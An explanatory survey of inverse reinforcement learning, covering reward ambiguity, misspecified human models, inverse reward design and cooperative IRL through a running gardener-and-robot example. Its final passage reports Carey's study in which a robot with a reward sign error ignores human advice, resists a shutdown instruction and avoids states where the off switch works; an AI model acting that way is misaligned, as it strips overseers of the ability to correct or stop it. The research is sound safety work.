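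Cao and colleagues connect the problem to a 1976 argument by the economist Robert Lucas. People adapt their decisions to government policy, so a pattern in past behaviour may disappear when the policy changes. Predicting how people will respond to the new policy requires knowing what they want, which their past behaviour leaves ambiguous.

Economists often set the missing numbers by convention, for instance by making the reward for one action in each state zero. Whether this is safe depends on the prediction. In the park, such a convention might produce the gardener with a penalty of 4.1 for the flowers and no interest in deliveries. If the park introduces a toll of 2 for using the path, the path's lead over the bed falls from 4.1 to 2.1 for both this imaginary gardener and the real one, so the convention gives the correct prediction that she will take the path on 89% of trips. This works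 because adding the same known amount to two rewards that differ by shaping leaves them differing by the same shaping.

If building work instead makes the path a ten-step detour, the convention predicts that she will still take it on 98.4% of trips, because under that convention she has no reason to hurry, but the real gardener would take it on 47%. The Danish car tax resembles the toll if it only adds a known cost to buying a car. A tax reform that also changes how prices or incomes develop over time resembles the detour, and the prediction may then depend on an arbitrary convention.

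### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine designed AIRL, the adversarial method that leaves a usable reward behind, to learn rewards that transfer. Its classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the expert, and has the form

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's policy, and $g$ and $h$ are neural networks. When training ends with the classifier outputting 0.5 everywhere, $f$ must equal $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. For a maximum causal entropy expert with $\alpha = 1$ in a deterministic environment, this logarithm is the reward for the step, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. So $h$ can represent the values and $g$ the reward. After training, the designer keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

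The method relies on $g$ depending only on the state. A potential of 10 on the flower bed adds 9 to the reward for leaving the junction towards the bed and nothing to the reward for leaving towards the path. If the junction has the same reward whichever way the robot goes, that reward cannot include this difference. This rules out the shaped reward that misled the robot at a discount factor of 0.5.

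Fu and colleagues tested transfer in two simulations. In the first, an agent learned a reward in a maze, and a new agent trained on that reward after the researchers moved the wall. The state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. In the second, the reward came from a four-legged robot with working legs, and the new agent had to move with two of its legs disabled. There, the state-only reward did much better than the alternatives but considerably worse than the true reward. A version of AIRL whose reward could also depend on the action transferred badly in both tests, as did a policy that GAIL had copied from the expert.

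Even if the reward depends only on the state, the expert's behaviour does not always determine it. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Cao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. They point out that Fu and colleagues had given a similar condition but left the role of the agent's choices unclear. If the agent has only one action, for example, a random environment can still link all the states, but watching the agent reveals nothing about the reward.

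The park fails this condition because the robot can reach the second point on the path only from the first. Adding 9 to the reward at the first point and subtracting 10 at the second makes no difference to anyone who always passes through both. The change would matter to a robot that could turn back after the first point.

A state-only reward may also be wrong for the task. It can penalise being in the flower bed, but not the extra fuel that one action uses in the same place. Cao and colleagues derive a test of whether an expert's reward could be state-only. Under such a reward, she can prefer one action to another only because of where it leads, so differences in the values of the next states must account for all her odds of choosing one action over another. If no set of values fits those odds, her reward cannot depend on the state alone. A successful fit does not prove that her reward is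 state-only, because other reward functions explain the same behaviour.

### Keeping every reward that fits

A learner can also keep all the candidates. The set of reward functions that fit the data is called the feasible set, and Alberto Maria Metelli and several colleagues had already studied ways of estimating it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object to the usual practice of picking one reward from this set and planning as if it were the true one. They recommend the decision whose loss is smallest in the worst case:

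$$\min_{x}\; \max_{R \in \text{feasible set}} \; \text{loss}(R, x).$$

When the decision $x$ is a policy for a new environment, the loss is its regret there. For the six-step path with the perfect gardener, suppose the learner knows that $c$ is between 0.9 and 10. If the robot always takes the path, the worst case is $c = 0.9$, with a regret of 2.2. If it always crosses the bed, the worst case is $c = 10$, with a regret of 6.9. Always taking the path is the better of these two, but the rule selects a policy that crosses on about 24% of trips, which limits the average regret to 1.7 in both extreme cases. This result depends on the upper limit for $c$, which did not come from the gardener's behaviour. With a limit of 100, the robot would cross on about 2% of trips.

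Lazzati and Metelli's approach also quantifies the worst-case loss that the ambiguity could cause. Skalse and colleagues' test has only two outcomes, so a set of candidates that differ trivially fails it just as one with disastrous differences does. A designer can go ahead if the worst-case loss is 0.01, but a large loss is a reason to collect more data.

The paper's algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves a narrower problem than planning. It estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another by finding the largest and smallest differences in value that the feasible set allows and taking the midpoint. In a small test, a simulated person, Alice, valued three kinds of object on a road. The algorithm received one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three between trajectories. Alice's true preference for the first policy was 0.39, and the feasible set allowed anything from −0.62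 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, had a worst-case error of 0.82, half the 1.64 that was possible when picking an arbitrary reward from the set. But the range included both negative and positive values, so the six pieces of feedback were not enough to determine which policy Alice preferred.

Additional feedback shrinks the feasible set, some kinds more than others. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between short pieces of behaviour can, in theory, determine the reward for every step that is possible in the environment. If people's errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, the odds that someone prefers a single step to no step at all reveal the reward for that step. Comparisons without errors reveal less, because they show only which piece is better. Determining the reward exactly also requires the same people to make the same comparisons many times. Even then, the comparisons don't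 determine the reward for steps that only become possible in a new environment, such as reversing out of a flower bed.

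## What if the expert is not the optimiser the method assumes?

Suppose the gardener is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, but the learner thinks she is more patient than she is and assumes 0.99. She takes the path on 98.4% of trips, so it is worth 4.1 more to her than the bed. With the depot's reward fixed at 10, the learner calculates that the path is worth 9.8 and the bed $9.9 - c$. It therefore solves

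$$9.8 - (9.9 - c) = 4.1$$

and gets a $c$ of about 4.2, although the true value is 5. If the robot then plans with the correct discount factor of 0.9, it crosses the bed when the path takes nine steps. By the learned reward, crossing is worth 4.8 and the path 4.3, but the true value of crossing is 4. If the robot plans with 0.99 instead, it errs the other way and accepts detours of up to 56 steps, though the people would rather it crossed the bed from ten steps on.

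This is misspecification, a mismatch between the behavioural model a method assumes and how the expert behaves. When a reward is only ambiguous, the true one is still among the candidates, and the right observations can narrow them down. Here the learner has converged on a single wrong estimate, and a million more trips past the same flower bed would only increase its confidence in 4.2. Watching the gardener somewhere else can reveal the mismatch. On a ten-step detour, the learner predicts that she will take the path on 97% of trips, but she takes it on 47%. That gap doesn't show which of the learner's assumptions is wrong.

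### Separating what people want from how they plan

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner can never infer both the gardener's reward and her way of choosing from behaviour alone if its designer assumes nothing about her rationality.

They call the link between reward and behaviour a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a person's skill, biases and blind spots. The learner knows the person's policy $\pi$ completely and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

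Their first premise is that every reward function fits. Whatever $R$ is, some planner returns $\pi$ regardless of the reward it receives, and that planner together with $R$ accounts for everything the person does. Here are four explanations of a gardener who always takes the path:

| Planner | Reward | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best route | −5 for flowers, 10 for the depot | She plans well for sensible goals |
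| Chooses the worst route | 5 for flowers, −10 for the depot | She wants to trample flowers and prevent deliveries, and always gets it wrong |
| Does what she does, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action she in fact takes, 0 for others | She wants to do exactly what she does |

All four fit a complete record of her behaviour, and we can extend each to any other park. Observing her in more environments therefore doesn't help, although it did with ordinary ambiguity. The choice between the four still matters, because a robot that maximised the trampler's reward would cross the bed on every trip.

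The second premise is that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward gives $\pi$, so no such pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. The explanations in the last two rows need little more than a copy of $\pi$, so they are close to this minimum. The trampler's explanation is the sensible one with two signs reversed, so the two have nearly the same length. This assumes a programming language that can express such operations briefly, since in a contrived language any pair we like could have the shortest program. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

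Thirdly, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their reasons is that a reasonable explanation has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgments about what counts as a bias vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple rule for making these judgments despite a very long search.

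If all three premises hold, a learner that selects the simplest pair will select a degenerate one. To avoid this, it needs assumptions about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share such assumptions.

### Are modest assumptions enough?

The third premise is the weakest. The complexity of the reasonable explanation doesn't establish it, because the behaviour is complex too. If people's behaviour comes from wants and imperfect planning, the shortest program that produces it may contain exactly those two parts. The degenerate explanations contain the behaviour, so they would be no shorter. The argument also seems to prove too much. We could "explain" all of physics by putting every event in history into the initial conditions and adding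 a law that does nothing, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding physical laws.

This reply doesn't rule out the trampler, whose explanation is at most slightly longer than the sensible one and might be shorter. In physics, such a pair would be harmless. As the follow-up post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, no data can change the relative probability of two theories that always make the same predictions, but we can use either of them to predict. For a robot, the choice between two rewards matters because it has to act on the one it gets.

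A more practical reply is to accept the theorem and add an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that, with enough data, minimal assumptions will suffice. Suppose only that the gardener takes better actions more often than worse ones. That rules out the trampler, who always takes the worse route, but not a gardener who wants nothing or one who wants to do exactly what she does. To rule out both, we also need an assumption about the reward, such as that only flowers and deliveries count and that a delivery is worth 10.

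Any $c$ above 0.9 remains possible. The modest assumptions are enough to choose the right route in this park, but with them we learn no more about $c$ than we would from a perfect gardener. We can learn more from the 98.4% figure only if we assume a precise formula for her mistakes.

Even the modest assumption that an expert chooses the better route more often than not can be false. Suppose a gardener with $c = 5$ looks only two steps ahead. The depot at the end of the path is further away than that, so the path seems worth nothing to her and the bed seems worth $9 - 5 = 4$. She crosses the flowers on every trip, and a learner that makes the assumption concludes that $c$ is below 0.9.

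### How much error can a method tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this question precise. Let $f$ be the behavioural model that the learner assumes and $g$ the one that describes the expert. If the true reward is $R^*$, the learner sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and settles on some $R_h$ with

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

The model $f$ is robust to $g$ if $R_h$ is always equivalent to $R^*$. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

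The Boltzmann model does well by the weaker standard, leading to the right optimal policies whenever the expert gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability. Suppose the gardener takes the better route on 95% of trips, however much better it is. A Boltzmann learner calculates $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$ and infers a $c$ of about 3.8, whether her true $c$ is 1 or 500. The robot then correctly takes the path. But if her true $c$ is 500, the robot will choose the wrong route once the path takes eight steps.

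By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong temperature, and the maximum causal entropy model only to a wrong weight on entropy. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, so a learner with the wrong $\beta$ recovers the true reward on a different scale. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point, but adds that the rescaled reward must be one the learner can consider.

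Our park doesn't meet this condition, because we fixed the depot's reward at 10. A learner that assumes $\beta = 2$ when the true value is 1 infers a $c$ of 2.95. Its robot crosses the bed once the path takes six steps, with a regret of about 1.9. If the learner could also change the depot's reward, it could halve both $c$ and that reward, to 2.5 and 5, and the wrong $\beta$ would do no harm. A designer who fixes one reward to set the scale therefore has to get the temperature right as well.

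The optimality model tolerates no error, partly because it fails the stricter standard even when the expert is perfect. It also cannot account for a mistake, such as the gardener's one careless crossing in 100 trips.

A yes-or-no standard treats a tiny error like a disastrous one, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error by the STARC distance between the learned reward and the true one. They find that if the learner assumes a discount factor that is even slightly wrong, no guarantee can be better than half the maximum distance, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards.

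We can see where the half comes from by judging rewards with the expert's discount factor. If two rewards differ only by potential shaping under the learner's discount factor, the learner may return either. But if the potential is large enough, the two rewards rank policies in nearly opposite orders under the expert's discount factor. This puts them almost the maximum distance apart, so one of them must be at least about half that distance from the true reward. The same argument works for wrong transition probabilities, with redistribution over next states in place of shaping.

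Small errors in the observed policy can be as bad. A Boltzmann-rational gardener takes the path on 50.25% of trips if $c$ is 0.91 and on 49.75% if it is 0.89. These two rewards rank the routes in opposite orders, but misrecording one trip in 200 is enough to make one gardener's behaviour look like the other's. Skalse and Abate prove that every behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward has this weakness.

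### Worst cases and typical ones

Each of these theorems shows that the inference goes badly for some reward, but not that it goes badly for most rewards or for the ones that people have. When the only unknown in the park is $c$, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 is wrong by 0.8, whatever $c$ is. If it assumes 0.89, it is wrong by only 0.08. A better assumption gives a better answer here because fixing all the other rewards rules out a large hidden potential. A large STARC distance can also be harmless, as it was for penalties of 0.89 and 0.91.

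According to Skalse and Abate, Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with many models of human error from behavioural psychology, and found that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward but that a more accurate model reduces them. So the danger extends beyond contrived rewards, and improving an imperfect model is worth the effort.

### Impatience, false beliefs and missing options

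Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, with a fixed discount factor. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward after $t$ steps a weight of $1/(1 + kt)$. This weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly, so people can change their minds as a reward approaches.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 and the benefit afterwards is worth 30. With $k = 1$, the plan to buy and exercise is worth

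$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1$$

beforehand, which is better than going home for 0. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, and going home is better. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated one foresees this and doesn't buy it, while a resolute one sticks to the original plan. A learner that assumes a perfect exponential discounter can explain the naive person only by supposing that buying an unused membership is not a cost to her.

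Steinhardt and Evans simulate a similar mistake in an essay on misspecification. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or never. After Alice has waited six days, a learner that allows only for random errors is very confident that the task matters less to her than the work it takes. When she does it, the learner attributes the whole sequence to random error, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care.

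Even knowing exactly how someone discounts may not remove the ambiguity about their reward. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every task with a fixed limit on its length, a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour is consistent with rewards that have different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when the exponential discounter gives the first step of delay the same weight as the hyperbolic one, which in the gym example means a discount factor of 0.5.

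An expert's false beliefs can mislead a learner just as badly. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the learner assumes she knew it was closed, it may infer that she wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting passwords may appear to enjoy resetting them. In the park, a gardener who hasn't heard about the new tulips drives over them, and the learner infers that she doesn't care about flowers.

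The learner can also be wrong about what the expert is able to do. Suppose a locked gate that the learner doesn't know about blocks the way to the flower bed. The gardener has to take the path on every trip. A Boltzmann learner sees no crossings and infers an enormous penalty for them, even if the gardener doesn't care about flowers. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that mistakes about the available choices can be catastrophic.

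Experts may also change while the learner watches. A gardener who takes the path on 95% of trips may make random mistakes throughout, or she may have crossed the bed only during her first week. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning. Earlier work on modelling human errors assumed a fixed policy, according to the paper. It makes weaker assumptions than noisy optimality.

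Predicting an expert's actions accurately does little to ensure that a learner has inferred the right reward. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A learner that correctly infers her goal but makes small errors about how she pursues it may well predict fewer of her actions correctly.

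### When irrationality helps

An irrational expert can be at least as informative as a perfect one if the learner knows what kind of irrationality it is dealing with. For example, the learner can infer the size of $c$ from how often the Boltzmann-rational gardener makes mistakes. Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan made the general point in their 2019 paper *Irrationality can help reward inference*.

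Systematic errors can help in the same way. If the learner knows that a gardener looks only two steps ahead, it can infer from her crossing the bed that $9 - c$ is positive, so $c$ is below 9. A perfect gardener who takes the path never provides an upper limit on $c$. But a learner that mistakes the short-sighted gardener for a perfect one concludes that $c$ is at most 0.9, a much tighter limit than her behaviour supports.

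### Estimating the bias

One repair is to include particular biases in the behavioural model and estimate them together with the reward. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for hyperbolic discounting and short-sighted planning. As Armstrong and Mindermann explain, repeated mistakes mislead a learner that expects only random ones. With $c = 5$, a Boltzmann-rational gardener crosses the bed on 1.6% of trips, so ten crossings in a row would be extremely unlikely. The learner will lower its estimate of $c$ unless its model can explain the crossings another way, such as by short-sightedness.

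Rawat and Rust note that economists, who face a similar choice, often assume a known discount factor and beliefs that match the true probabilities. If the beliefs are right and the rewards satisfy certain restrictions, the discount factor can be estimated too. In the park, suppose we know that a delivery is worth 10 and watch the gardener with paths of three and ten steps. Her choices fit both a discount factor of 0.9 with $c = 5$ and one of about 0.67 with $c = 6.3$. Watching her with a third path, of four steps, rules out the wrong pair.

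When the reward is known, researchers can instead estimate beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which the server's reward was set at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The researchers could then infer how the players believed their serving strategy affected their chances of winning. Few tasks outside sport have such a clear reward.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the whole planner from data. They first assumed that people plan in the same way across a set of tasks, so the method can't explain each task with a different bias. This isn't enough, because consistently minimising the opposite reward produces the same behaviour as maximising the true one. They therefore added an assumption weaker than Boltzmann rationality. One version of the method starts with a nearly rational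 planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. Another learns the planner from tasks whose rewards are already known.

In the park, the designer might send the gardener across gravel, where nobody minds the wheels, and offer her a small reward in two steps or a large one in three. If she always takes the small one, the learner can infer that she is short-sighted and allow for it when she reaches the flowers. This works only if she plans the same way in both places and the designer is right that she doesn't care about gravel. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues had significant practical difficulties learning the planner and the reward in two stages.

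### Learning from several imperfect experts

Daniel Brown and colleagues (2019) use ranked demonstrations, none of which has to be good. The learner fits a reward function that gives higher totals to the trajectories people rank higher. Suppose the gardener makes three trips that flatten 30, 20 and 10 tulips, and people rank them in that order from worst to best. A reward that fits this ranking may well favour flattening none, even though nobody demonstrated such a trip. But if the gentler trips were also slower, the learned reward may favour slow deliveries.

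Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that rankings also don't help when the demonstrators are equally good at different things. Their method requires an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and it keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set, and the true reward stays in it as long as the limits are correct.

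Suppose one gardener always crosses the bed, and we know this loses at most 4.5. Crossing loses $c - 0.9$, so $c$ is at most 5.4. We don't need to know why she crosses to get this limit. Another gardener takes the path, and we know she loses at most 0.5, so $c$ is at least 0.4.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They scored each learned reward by how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under that reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method favours whatever demonstrators do most often, and most of them ignored most of the portals.

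They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators that could each use one of five tools. The resulting model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one about 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method. Both experiments used artificial demonstrators whose weaknesses the researchers had designed.

With real people, someone has to supply the limits. If we assumed the bed-crossing gardener loses at most 2, we would conclude that $c$ is at most 2.9 and exclude the true value of 5. When the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs.

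## Can a hand-written reward be treated as evidence about the goal?

Writing a reward function is a choice, and a robot can learn what people want from it, as it can from their other choices. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should work out which true rewards would have led a sensible designer to write that function for the situations they had in mind, rather than simply maximise the written reward.

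Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot at a site with no flower bed, giving 10 for reaching the depot and nothing for flowers. A designer who loved flowers could have written the same function, because it makes the robot behave perfectly at that site. The omission is therefore no evidence about whether the designer cares about flowers. If the robot moves to a park with a flower bed, it should still consider it possible that the designer doesn't want it to cross the bed.

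### From a written reward to the true one

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. Let $w$ be the weights of the true reward and $\tilde w$ the weights that the designer wrote. Let $\phi(\tilde w)$ be the feature expectations of a robot that pursues $\tilde w$ in the training environment. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \phi(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \phi(v)\big)\, dv.$$

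This is the Boltzmann model again, with the designer choosing among reward functions $v$ instead of routes. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Multiplying this likelihood by a prior over $w$ gives the posterior, as in Bayesian IRL.

Suppose the designer could have written a flower penalty of 0 or 5, the true $c$ is also either 0 or 5 with equal probability, and $\beta$ is 1. The designer writes 0. What the robot can infer depends on where the designer tested it:

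| Test site | Chance of writing 0 if $c = 0$ | Chance of writing 0 if $c = 5$ | Probability that $c = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flower bed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Wide bed, four steps across | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Narrow bed, as in the park | 71% | 1.6% | 2.2% |

At the first two sites, the robot takes the same route whichever penalty the designer writes, so the choice of penalty is not evidence about the goal. At the third, a designer who cared about flowers would have seen the robot drive over them and would probably have written a different penalty.

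The robot can't leave out the normalising constant $Z(w)$, because it depends on $w$. If the designer had written 5 after testing beside the narrow bed, the robot would have taken the path, which is worth 8.1 whatever $c$ is. The numerator would be the same for every $c$, so the robot could tell only from the denominator that the designer had rejected a route across the flowers. But $Z(w)$ is hard to compute, because it sums over every reward function the designer might have written, and finding $\phi(v)$ for each one means solving a planning problem. With ten weights and ten possible values for each, that is ten billion planning problems.

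Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of reward functions. The other replaces it with the normalising constant from maximum-entropy IRL, which sums over possible trajectories instead of possible reward functions. With the second approximation, the robot acts as if it had watched $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. This discards what the designer wrote about anything absent from the training site.

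### Acting on the uncertainty

A robot that maximises expected reward makes little use of this uncertainty, because it plans with the average penalty. If the robot assigns 90% probability to $c = 0$ and 10% to $c = 5$, the average penalty is 0.5, so it crosses the flowers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample reward functions from the posterior and choose the trajectory that does best in the worst case. In the worst case, the route through the flower bed is worth 4 and the path is worth 8.1, so this robot takes the path.

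But the worst case depends on a reference point. Suppose we score each route by how much better it is than the bed route. The bed route then always scores 0, while the path route scores −0.9 if $c$ is 0, so the cautious robot drives over the tulips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and found that the average feature counts from the training environment worked best. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

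The main example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Its designer, Alice, expects only dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later encounters lava. A robot that follows the written reward literally drives straight through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design infers that any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, and it goes round the lava.

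The experiments used grid maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass for training, and added 5% lava for testing. In the simplest version, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. Another version imitated the boat race, where points and winning normally go together. Its two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. The cautious robot could not tell which sensor mattered, so it headed for a target that both sensors identified. It avoided lava reliably in both versions.

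In two harder versions, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. When Alice fitted her reward directly to these measurements, using 1,000 examples of each familiar terrain, the results were about as good as before. Reward functions that happened to penalise lava's measurements fitted her choice as well as her own reward function did. When she instead began by training a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

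A robot that cautiously avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss good things, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

A deeper weakness is what the method assumes about designers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the method takes as known, including the set of reward functions the designer chose from and how the robot behaves under each. The model also assumes that errors are random and that bad ones are rare. But most participants in Booth and colleagues' grid game made the same mistake, and one of them wrote a reward under which the agent never eats. A robot that expected only random errors would treat that reward as good evidence that its author wanted the agent never to eat.

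### Teaching a robot that knows it is a pupil

Designers and demonstrators usually know that a robot will learn from what they do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines it. The robot starts with a prior over $\theta$, and each player sees the state and the other's actions.

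Ordinary IRL has two problems that this game avoids. First, a robot that infers that someone wants coffee and adopts that goal as its own will try to get coffee for itself, whereas the robot in the game tries to get it for the person. Second, ordinary IRL assumes that the person acts as if alone, which can be a poor way to teach the robot.

In the paper's example, a human makes two items, in any combination of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose the true $\theta$ is 0.49, so a staple is worth slightly more than a paperclip.

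| Human makes | Robot infers | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | $\theta$ is below 0.5, on average 0.25 | 90 staples | $92 \times 0.51 = 46.92$ |
| 1 of each | $\theta$ is 0.5 | 50 of each | $1 + 50 = 51$ |

Someone acting as if alone makes two staples, which earns 1.02 immediately instead of the 1 from making one of each, but loses more than 4 later because the robot can't tell a slight preference from a strong one. It is better to make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. At these limits, 92 of the preferred item are worth 51, the same as 51 of each.

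The example proves that expert demonstrations are not always the best lessons, but the gain from teaching is small. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, acting as if alone earns 69 and teaching earns about 69.3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features. An expert went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstration also visited other good places. It chose the trajectory $\tau$ that maximised

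$$\theta \cdot \phi(\tau) - \eta\, \|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2,$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is what the trajectory collects, $\phi_\theta$ is what a robot using maximum-entropy IRL would expect from someone with the true reward, and $\eta$ sets how much reward to give up for clarity. Robots that watched the teaching demonstrations had lower regret and more accurate rewards. The teachers were programs that knew exactly how the robot would learn.

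### Will people play their part?

Suppose the gardener wants to teach the robot that the lawn is a better shortcut than the flower bed, in case the path floods. She could cross the lawn once, losing 2.1 in reward. A robot that interprets the crossing as a lesson may draw the right conclusion, but one that assumes she is just driving to the depot will infer that the lawn's penalty is at most 0.9, when it is really 3.

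Assuming that a person is teaching when they aren't is a worse mistake than the reverse. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning whether people may walk on the grass. A person who is allowed on the grass and isn't teaching takes the pavement half the time, while one who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts out thinking the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees the person take the pavement. If it expects no teaching, it concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability two thirds. If it expects teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, which is wrong if the person was allowed on the grass but wasn't teaching.

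Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game where both players receive the same payoff. Write $N$ for a person who acts normally and $r_N$ for the robot that responds best to her. $T$ is a person who adapts to $r_N$ by teaching, and $r_T$ is the robot that responds best to $T$. From worst to best, the payoffs are

$$U(N, r_T) \;\le\; U(N, r_N) \;\le\; U(T, r_N) \;\le\; U(T, r_T).$$

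The outer inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the kind of person it expects. The middle one holds because teaching $r_N$ is at least as good as acting normally in front of it. Therefore, a robot that wrongly expects teaching never does better than one that wrongly expects no teaching.

They also tested the robots on demonstrations by 60 people in a grid game with three colours of tile, each safe or dangerous. In half of the conditions, people only had to score points, and in the other half they were also rewarded for what a learner gained from watching. The robot that expected no teaching was slightly better at guessing which colours were dangerous, even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that people varied in how much they taught. Letting the robot estimate this for each person did not help.

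Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program both players to follow an agreed policy. One reply is to have the game assume less about the human. Solving a problem with a single decision-maker and a hidden $\theta$ gives the best pair of policies, but the number of actions in that problem grows exponentially with the number of possible rewards. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. Teaching still emerged in the solutions. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, which may mean making them simpler.

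Finding the best pair of policies is still intractable in general, according to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), which uses another name for this kind of game. The paper develops learning rules for the special case where the players communicate.

### When the true reward is not a candidate

The robot can only infer a reward that it considers possible. If its candidates for $c$ stop at 0.5, it will treat every trip the gardener takes along the path as a mistake, no matter how many she takes.

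Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that an error in a robot's reward function can undermine human control. Earlier work had found that a robot uncertain about the reward has a reason to obey a shutdown instruction, since the instruction is evidence that its plan is bad. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ and a safe one is worth 1, with $\theta$ equally likely to be 0 or 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead. That robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human advises and whatever it believes about $\theta$, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. In 5% of games the human loses 50 as a result, and these losses outweigh everything the working robots can gain.

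Requiring the robot to obey a shutdown command makes the average positive again, at 0.9, provided that the human uses the command well. But the faulty robot avoids the state in which the command works if it can. Carey concludes that uncertainty about the reward is no substitute for a working off switch.

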